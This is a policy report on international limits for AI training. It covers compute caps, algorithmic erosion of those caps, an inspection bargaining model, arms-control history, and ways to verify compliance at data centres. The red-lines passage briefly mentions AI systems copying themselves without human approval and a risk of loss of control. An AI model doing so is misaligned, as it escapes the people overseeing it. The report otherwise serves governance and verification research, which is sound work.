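- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

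Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are public, so anyone could try to improve them.

The ban would prohibit training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, which it released for free. Five thousand H100 chips would reach the limit in about six days. The European Union's threshold is ten times higher, and exceeding it only brings extra duties, not a ban.

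The draft's rules on chips mostly concern their location. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips, and could use them remotely and continue running existing models. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and the United States and China could together cap yearly production. Military data centres would fall under the same limits, though foreign inspectors might get less access to them.

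The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, make it practical to train them across many small sites, or improve AI chips and their manufacture. Where it prohibits research, it also bans funding, teaching and publishing that research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance AI's general abilities.

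Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The training ban would restrict American developers most, because they train the largest models. But the restrictions on chip research would hurt China, whose chipmakers are behind and hope to catch up. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need both American and Chinese consent, so the United States could keep blocking sales of the machines China most wants. A Chinese negotiator would probably see these terms as asking China to agree to American export controls.

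### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together perform 6.4 × 10^15. They pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format, in which the chip works about twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unmonitored cluster this size could easily pass the reporting threshold but would have to run it for years to reach the banned one.

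The ceiling on further training of existing models is much easier to break. Sixteen chips can perform 10^23 operations in about six months, or in 73 days under MIRI's assumptions. Someone could therefore download a strong public model and train it past the legal limit on hardware that nobody monitors. The paper mentions that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, but this would only double the time.

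Small clusters could also work together. If a hundred groups of 16 chips could train one model as efficiently as a single site, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. In practice this is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, and ordinary internet connections are too slow. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but a violation would be hard to notice, so the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

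### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

A cap on training compute gets weaker every year, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability. If the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, then after one year 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a model that takes 3 × 10^24 today, and after three years one that takes 2.7 × 10^25. A developer that obeyed the MIRI ban could then train a model as capable as one that now falls under the European rule.

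The cap would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have increased the compute behind the largest training runs about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold annual gains from algorithms, this means that effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, grows fifteenfold a year. A fixed cap would stop the growth in compute but not the gains from algorithms. Finke warns that even a cap below the amount of compute developers commonly use does not pause AI, because training data and algorithms keep improving.

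How fast the cap erodes depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and researchers are unsure of that rate. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. The central estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold, but their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They estimated how much capability rises when a developer adds compute without changing its methods, then attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. The first step relies on only three families of Meta models, with four models in each. Two of the families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. When the team tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, its central estimate rose to ninefold.

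There is also evidence for slower erosion. An earlier estimate held that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from by training small models and removing one innovation at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

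Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looked like progress in algorithms came from growing compute, and a treaty that froze compute would also slow progress in algorithms. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million adjustable numbers and took a tiny fraction of 10^22 FLOP to train, so the figure of 1.5 may be too low for a cap at 10^24.

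| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Work done by 10^24 FLOP after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until it does the work of 10^25 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Upper bound at small scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 3.4 × 10^24 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 |
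| 9 | Best-algorithm estimate of Ho and colleagues | 7.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 |

The parties could keep lowering the cap to compensate. With threefold gains each year, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They propose restricting the research that produces these gains instead.

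### When AI does the research

Automation could make the erosion much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips and no new human researchers. In the model, this requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do more research with each unit of computing. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other, so progress keeps accelerating only if each has a rate of return above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but either could plausibly be below 1.

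Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The biggest unknown was again how fast algorithms become more efficient, on which existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Acceleration lasted in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model ignores shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would create on purpose, so 49 percent is not a forecast for a world with a cap.

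The result still matters for a treaty because automated researchers are existing models running on existing chips, and a training cap does not restrict them. The MIRI draft lets owners keep running them. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. By October 2026, Tadepalli could cite AI companies that reported that AI had sped up their research. The case for leaving existing models unrestricted is therefore weaker than when MIRI published the draft.

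Governments could limit automation directly, for instance by capping the computing power a developer gives to AI agents working on AI. But an agent that writes training code looks much like one that writes any other software, so an inspector would need to know what the code was for. The rule would also burden the leading developers most, because they have the best agents and the most chips to run them on.

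### Objections to the draft

The most obvious drawback of a limit is that people would lose the benefits of models nobody was allowed to build. Finke thinks this is why most proposed limits are meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using today's AI, that the draft encourages specialised systems, and that no other field would tolerate a 10 percent chance of human extinction. But the 10 percent figure is a common guess among experts, and nobody has measured the chance. A government that thinks it is one in a thousand could reasonably prefer to have the benefits, such as new medicines.

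A government might also prefer to wait until AI is clearly dangerous. The paper argues that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, a treaty has to control both who trains new models and what every such existing model does, which would require more intrusive inspection. This is a good argument for stopping early, but it doesn't show that 10^24 is the right place to stop.

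Scher and colleagues admit that their thresholds are guesses. They set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, to leave some margin for better algorithms. They also argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over vague words, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison helps only in part, because the capability achievable with 10^24 FLOP keeps rising, whereas the power of a 150-kiloton explosion is fixed.

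Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that compliance with any such numerical limit may not address the danger that led governments to adopt it. Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than the permitted operations, or that a model scored below a set level on a test, but someone would still have to show separately that the rule dealt with that danger.

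The research restrictions may be the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues agree that they are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop the erosion. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress. They hope the restrictions can be fairly narrow. They also think countries could check compliance, because few people have the skills for this work, perhaps 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom hundreds are critical. But the companies that make the chips employ about a million people, and the draft also restricts some of their ordinary work.

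The line between general and specialised research may also be impossible to draw in advance. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which would have looked like a permitted application. American courts might object to limits on research as well. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates free speech.

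Developers can also improve a model after its main training by training it further on particular tasks, giving it more time to compute each answer, or finding better ways to prompt it. The draft limits further training with its 10^23 ceiling. It does not ban new prompting methods, because they don't change the model's weights, though the technical body could test models again and tighten the limits. Scher and colleagues accept that gains from giving models more time to compute could undermine their plan. They believe the limits would have been sufficient if governments had adopted them in 2025, but become less adequate with delay.

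### Red lines, tests and a slower pace

Most other proposals would restrict much less. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They left the exact lines to governments, but the organisers' examples included bans on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that copy themselves without human approval. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons comes close to the first of these bans.

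Red lines forbid the outcomes people fear and leave nearly all current business alone, so accepting them means giving up little. For the same reason, they may restrain nobody until a developer is about to cross one. A ban on self-copying systems also needs a test for whether a system can copy itself, and a developer might find out only when the system does it. The MIRI ban, by contrast, stops many harmless models to leave a wide margin of safety before a dangerous one.

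Mandatory testing would come between the two. Baker and colleagues, for example, describe a rule requiring developers to test each new frontier model for how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely. This would slow developers down, but they would lose a product only if they couldn't fix the problem. The rule also resembles the exchange of testing practices that Bessent hopes to have with China. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what counts as unmanageable, and developers could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

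Baker and colleagues consider rules only for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months, so such rules would start to apply a little above the level that MIRI wants to ban. They would not apply to hobbyists or most universities.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A treaty would need a more exact term than these company promises.

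An agreement could cap the compute used in training runs and raise the cap slowly each year. Suppose the United States and China allowed the largest training runs to double every year instead of growing fivefold. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of fifteenfold. After three years it would be 216 times today's level instead of 3,375 times. Developers could still release better models every year, and researchers would have more time to study each generation before the next arrived. MIRI would consider this limit inadequate because it would not stop anyone from eventually building superintelligence.

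The two governments would probably disagree about where the doubling should start. The United States would keep its lead if each began from its own largest training run, but China could catch up if both had the same ceiling.

An agreement could instead try to limit the growth of capability itself, but that growth is hard to measure over short periods. In simulations, a method from Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations without one, so a treaty that relied on it would produce many false accusations.

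## How much inspection a deal needs and how much it can bear

An inspector who can find forbidden AI training will probably also see things the host wants to keep secret, and may be able to exploit them. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect.

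### A model of arming and inspection

The model has two states, a builder that might arm and a watcher that wants to stop it. In each period, the watcher either offers a division of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects any offer, and then decides whether to try to arm. An attempt is costly and may fail. The watcher may miss an attempt but never detects one that did not happen.

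Without a deal, the builder arms. It keeps inspectors out to protect information that would help the watcher in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the watcher expects anyway.

Under a deal, the builder promises not to arm and the watcher gives it better terms in return. If the watcher catches the builder cheating, the deal ends. Terms that keep both sides in the deal exist if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

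The symbols mean:

- δ: patience, or what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today
- λ: the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period
- τ: the chance that the watcher detects a period of cheating that has not yet succeeded
- S: the surplus, or how much more the two sides get in total with the deal than without it
- k: the cost to the builder of cheating for one period
- W: what the builder gets if its cheating succeeds
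- V: what the builder gets if the watcher catches it and the deal ends

The right side of the inequality is the builder's expected gain from cheating for one period, and the left side is the most it can expect to lose. The watcher can offer a reward of up to S for compliance, because giving more would leave it worse off than having no deal. The builder loses that reward if the watcher detects a failed attempt to cheat or if an attempt succeeds, since the watcher is bound to notice a success.

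In an invented example, δ is 0.95, k is 0.1, S is 3 and W − V is 8. If λ, the speed of cheating, is 0.1, the expected gain from cheating is 0.66, and the watcher must have at least a 0.15 chance of detecting it in each period. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises the gain to 1.42 and more than doubles the minimum chance of detection, to 0.37.

### When a short period of cheating is worth more

Progress in AI could raise λ, because automated researchers might get more done in a month of secret work, and W, because a small lead might give a country more power over its rivals. In the invented case with λ at 0.1, doubling W − V to 16 raises the necessary chance of detection from 0.15 to 0.44. If λ doubles as well, even certain detection can't deter cheating, because the builder succeeds too often before the watcher can respond. The gain from cheating is then 2.94, and the expected loss is at most 2.85.

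Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result. They find that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was. Their proof, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, assumes that periods are short, so that λ and k are small and the watcher can look and react many times before the builder is likely to succeed. That is a fair assumption about battleships, which took years to build.

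It is less safe for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Five thousand H100 chips would pass the training limit in the MIRI draft in about six days, so monthly inspections would leave time for several illegal runs between visits. One illegal run might not produce a decisive advantage, and λ could still be low. But if each run becomes more valuable, inspectors will have to come more often, because more thorough monthly visits won't make up for the time between them.

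Governments might also be less tempted to cheat than these numbers imply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks, and that each state would therefore rather not build it if the other does not. For a government that believes this, W − V is small or negative. In the invented case with λ at 0.1, if W − V is below about 1.05, a builder has no reason to cheat and the deal needs no inspection. But the watcher can't observe what the builder believes, so it would probably still want inspectors.

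### Why the builder may refuse

Inspection can also improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict. If it learns enough, it will do better by attacking, or by starting an arms race, than by keeping the deal. A builder that foresees this will refuse to open up that far, even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman express this security requirement as a second condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

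Here X is what the watcher would get from a conflict that began while the builder was still open to inspection. The left side adds up what each party could get by openly breaking the deal, the watcher by striking and the builder by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and later, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both parties.

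With the invented numbers, inspection can improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict by at most 2.3 if λ is 0.1 and 1.5 if λ is 0.2. Faster cheating therefore makes a deal harder, because the watcher needs more inspection and the builder can accept less of it.

The table combines the two requirements under three assumptions: the watcher can detect nothing without inspection, its gain in a conflict grows in proportion to detection, and the builder loses whatever the watcher gains.

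| Chance that cheating succeeds in a period | Watcher's gain in a conflict if inspection is perfect | Least detection the deal needs | Most detection the builder can bear | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | No |

The minimums are higher than before, and much higher in the last row, because a stronger watcher will demand more from the deal, which leaves less to reward the builder. In that row, the deal needs more than twice as much detection as the builder can safely allow.

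Better national technical means, such as satellites, could make a deal like this workable by letting the monitoring state see more from outside the country. But new technology can also make things worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) judges a technology by whether it helps states monitor from outside, whether the host can demonstrably control what the technology reveals, and whether it makes hiding easier. A sensor that detects illegal training might fail the second test if it also reveals how a developer trains its models.

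### Iraq, SALT I and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after 1991, the Cold War, and the talks between the world wars, which limited warships that spies could easily count. They calculate that the arms races in these settings made up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The figure shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not that it caused all that spending.

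After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to examine it, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

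Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That is hard to know, because a government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have invaded even after perfect inspections. The case more strongly supports the narrower claim that a state may keep inspectors out even when it has none of the weapons they are looking for.

The 1972 SALT I agreement, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, avoided inspections. In 1964 the United States had proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either, because Soviet visitors might learn about American warheads. Because satellites could count launch silos and submarines, SALT I limited those instead of the missiles themselves. Coe and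 Vaynman credit better satellites for the deal, though they also note that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains SALT I differently, although Jane Vaynman worked on both papers. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the late 1960s, the two no longer looked alike, because the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos while space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known sites. Both explanations could be right. For AI, the second suggests that better sensors may not be enough if forbidden and permitted work still look the same.

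The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did need inspectors, because the American and Soviet land-based missiles it eliminated travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. Some called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. American officials later realised that it would also give those inspectors access to American radar and stealth technology.

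In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous monitoring at only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the gate would distinguish banned missiles from a similar permitted type without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspection. In 1986 the head of the General Staff warned the Politburo that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised they were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the military was mainly hiding its own failings. Since the proposed inspections and the Soviet assessment changed in the same few years, the case can't show which mattered more. But it suggests that a country's limit on inspection depends partly on which officials decide what counts as a dangerous secret.

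### Where data centres fit among dual-use technologies

Nearly all technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two features that determine how much trouble this causes for an agreement. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on how the equipment looks, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who looks at one use may learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe assessed both features for 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons.

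| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits and a wide choice of ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: limits, but no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970: almost no limits |

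Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. But a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Reagan administration feared that inspecting spacecraft would expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in this corner, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

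Nuclear plants are equally ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for electricity or for bombs. States accepted inspectors at these plants because inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a state's armed forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

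Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and they expect so many weapons and products to use AI that states will refuse such access. This is a forecast, since AI is not one of their 24 cases and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors.

A limit on training compute would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, military and civilian. The cost to the economy might have been too high, and a broad ban on AI training is open to the same objection. Inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted running of existing models, which can use the same chips.

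Inspection is also harder to accept at a data centre with many kinds of users. A cloud site may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency at once, so inspecting it could expose all of them. A site that only trains frontier models would be closer to a uranium plant, with no unrelated users to expose. Governments could therefore make inspection easier to accept by requiring large training runs to take place at separate sites, though inspection could still expose the developer's own secrets.

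Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. The effects of an action are easier to see than the inside of a computer, but states could respond only after the damage was done. Some behaviour also stays hidden. The understanding reached in Shenzhen, for example, covers human involvement in military decisions, but an outsider who sees a missile strike can't tell whether a person or a machine decided on it.

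### Stolen weights, private owners and false alarms

An inspector may need to visit the building where a model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that stealing them could let a rival catch up quickly at very little cost. Anyone with enough chips can run a copied model, whereas a country whose inspector learned the design of a Soviet missile would still have needed a factory to build one.

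Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that the watcher loses its advantage once the builder shuts inspectors out. A country can't recover stolen weights by shutting inspectors out, so it can probably tolerate less inspection than the model implies. But *The Manhattan Trap* also holds that perfect security is impossible, and if spies can get the weights anyway, inspectors add less to the risk.

Inspectors might be able to carry out some checks without access to the model weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world rather than its individual servers. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that verifying AI agreements may require access to code as well as to data centres.

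Private ownership could make inspection safer because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, a site owned by a civilian company with no role in national security holds fewer dangerous secrets than a military one. American AI developers only partly fit that description, because the government also treats their technology as a source of national power. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that AI treaties, like nuclear ones, will have to restrict companies as well as governments while protecting sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's model treats each country as a single actor, but when a site is privately owned, the company risks its secrets while the whole country benefits from the deal. The US government might therefore accept inspections that a developer would oppose. During the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, companies pressed for limits on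 inspection to protect their trade secrets.

A bigger gap is that the model assumes there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their main results, but that more frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished. Iraq, one of their main cases, ended in a war over weapons that did not exist.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of sites. If each of 100 data centres had a 0.1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month would be about 9.5 percent. A deal that ended at the first alarm would then last less than a year on average, even if everyone complied. Inspectors could easily face error rates this high, since legal and illegal computing can look so similar.

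An agreement on AI would also have to restrain at least two builders. In the version of the model where both states can arm, the surplus has to be large enough to deter both from cheating. If both have the temptations of the invented case and the surplus stays at 3, the necessary detection rises from 0.15 to 0.40 when λ is 0.1, and from 0.37 to almost 1 when λ is 0.2. But stopping two build-ups should save more than stopping one, and if the surplus doubled to 6, the necessary detection would stay at 0.15 and 0.37.

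A third country is another party that could be tempted to defect, and it may not add much to the surplus. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that arms control is harder to maintain when more actors can get the technology and when one defection gives others a reason to defect. Each new member would also have to decide whether to let several rivals inspect its data centres.

An independent agency could do the inspecting for everyone and report only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, each country would have to trust the agency to report cheating by others and to keep secret whatever else it learned. The CIA reportedly used the inspectors in Iraq, which gives any future host a reason to doubt that its secrets would be kept.

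## How compliance with AI limits could be checked

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training must examine the computing a country has declared and look for computing it has not. Baker and colleagues divide each job in two. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run its developer described, and that the run and the model meet the rules. To rule out undeclared computing, they must account for everything the known data centres did and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

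Leaving out any of these checks would give developers an easy way to cheat. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, under a cap of 10^24. The report could be false, or the developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it trained. It could also report that run honestly and then do a second, unreported run, either in the same building or at a site the inspectors don't know about.

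### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a government that hid a violation from one would still have to hide it from the other five.

| Layer | What it measures | Who must trust what | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, model and data a chip uses | Inspectors must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Some features are on sale, but a hostile state might defeat them |
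| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides must trust the tap | Designs and early pilots |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Both sides must trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Several unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff report | Staff must trust that they can report safely | Could start soon |
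| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors question them | Inspectors must trust their own ability to spot lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can collect | Other countries must trust the agency's account | Already in use |

A chip's own security features would give inspectors the most detailed view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing seals off a program and its data, even from the machine's owner, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran. But American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors Nvidia's. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

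Network taps avoid part of this problem. They are separate devices that don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could inspect them closely or make them together. Technicians could also add some versions to existing chips.

A power meter can show roughly how much computing chips are doing, but not what they are computing. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the records were accurate, then check whether all the declared work added up to the total estimated from the sensors. Nobody knows how well this would work against an operator determined to cheat. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. No one has published a false-alarm rate for power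 readings either.

The other three layers rely on people. To take invented numbers, if each of 500 people who knew about an illegal run had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. The real chances wouldn't be independent, because fear of punishment would affect everyone at once. A government could also choose a small, loyal team, and it would need fewer people if AI did more of the research.

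Interviewers would look for contradictions between different people's accounts. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them. Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without anyone's permission, but if one makes an accusation, the accused country can deny it, and the other parties can't easily tell who is right.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records as supplements to the six layers because they are less robust.

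### A month at one data centre

Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has to show that it did no training run above 10^24 FLOP in a given month.

Inspectors start by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin this kind of inspection immediately if they let the inspectors in. Inspectors use the count to calculate how much computing the operator has to account for. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator must account for more than 90 percent of the total to rule out a hidden run of that size.

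The inspectors also need a record that the operator can't rewrite afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026) proposes sending all data that enters or leaves the site through a gateway that computes a hash of each batch. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors get only the hashes. If the inspectors later ask for a record, the operator has to produce data that matches the hash.

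The gateway has to work even if each side suspects the other's equipment. Splitters in its fibre-optic cables would copy the signal onto a second path. The operator could use its copy to confirm that the inspectors receive only correct hashes, and the inspectors could use theirs to confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes, so the two sides wouldn't have to trust the same processor.

An operator might also hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data, or in the packets' timing. To prevent this, the gateway would overwrite the labels and send packets on a fixed schedule. Some labels must be random for security, and whoever chose the random numbers could use them as a code. Each side would therefore commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

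A busy site produces too many records to check them all, so the inspectors would pick some at random. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who has falsified 0.1 percent of its records. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a large site needs about as many checks as a small one. But if only 0.01 percent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 27 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need 32,000 checks for a 96 percent chance. These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, the 96 percent chance would fall to 80 percent.

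To check a record, the operator would send the original data to a separate facility that both sides trust, which Harack and colleagues call a neutral data centre. Computers there would confirm that the data matches the hash, then repeat the calculation to see whether it gives the same result. Both governments would help build and guard the centre, and neither could see the data inside. The two sides might find it hard to agree on a location, since a host government could probably seize the centre if the agreement collapsed.

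The inspectors would also have secrets to protect. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model understands biological weapons. The test itself may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train its model to pass.

Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours they can explain. If the operator has accounted for 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent could have performed about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is half the limit. The site passes for that month, but two months of unexplained time would be enough for an illegal run. Twenty sites with the same gap would have enough unexplained time for ten illegal runs a month if they could work together.

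The operator might refuse to hand over a record. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to guess what the operator was hiding, which American officials got badly wrong in Iraq.

### What the gateway might miss

The gateway is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs to be validated in practice. Their software simulation of part of it handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. But they point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

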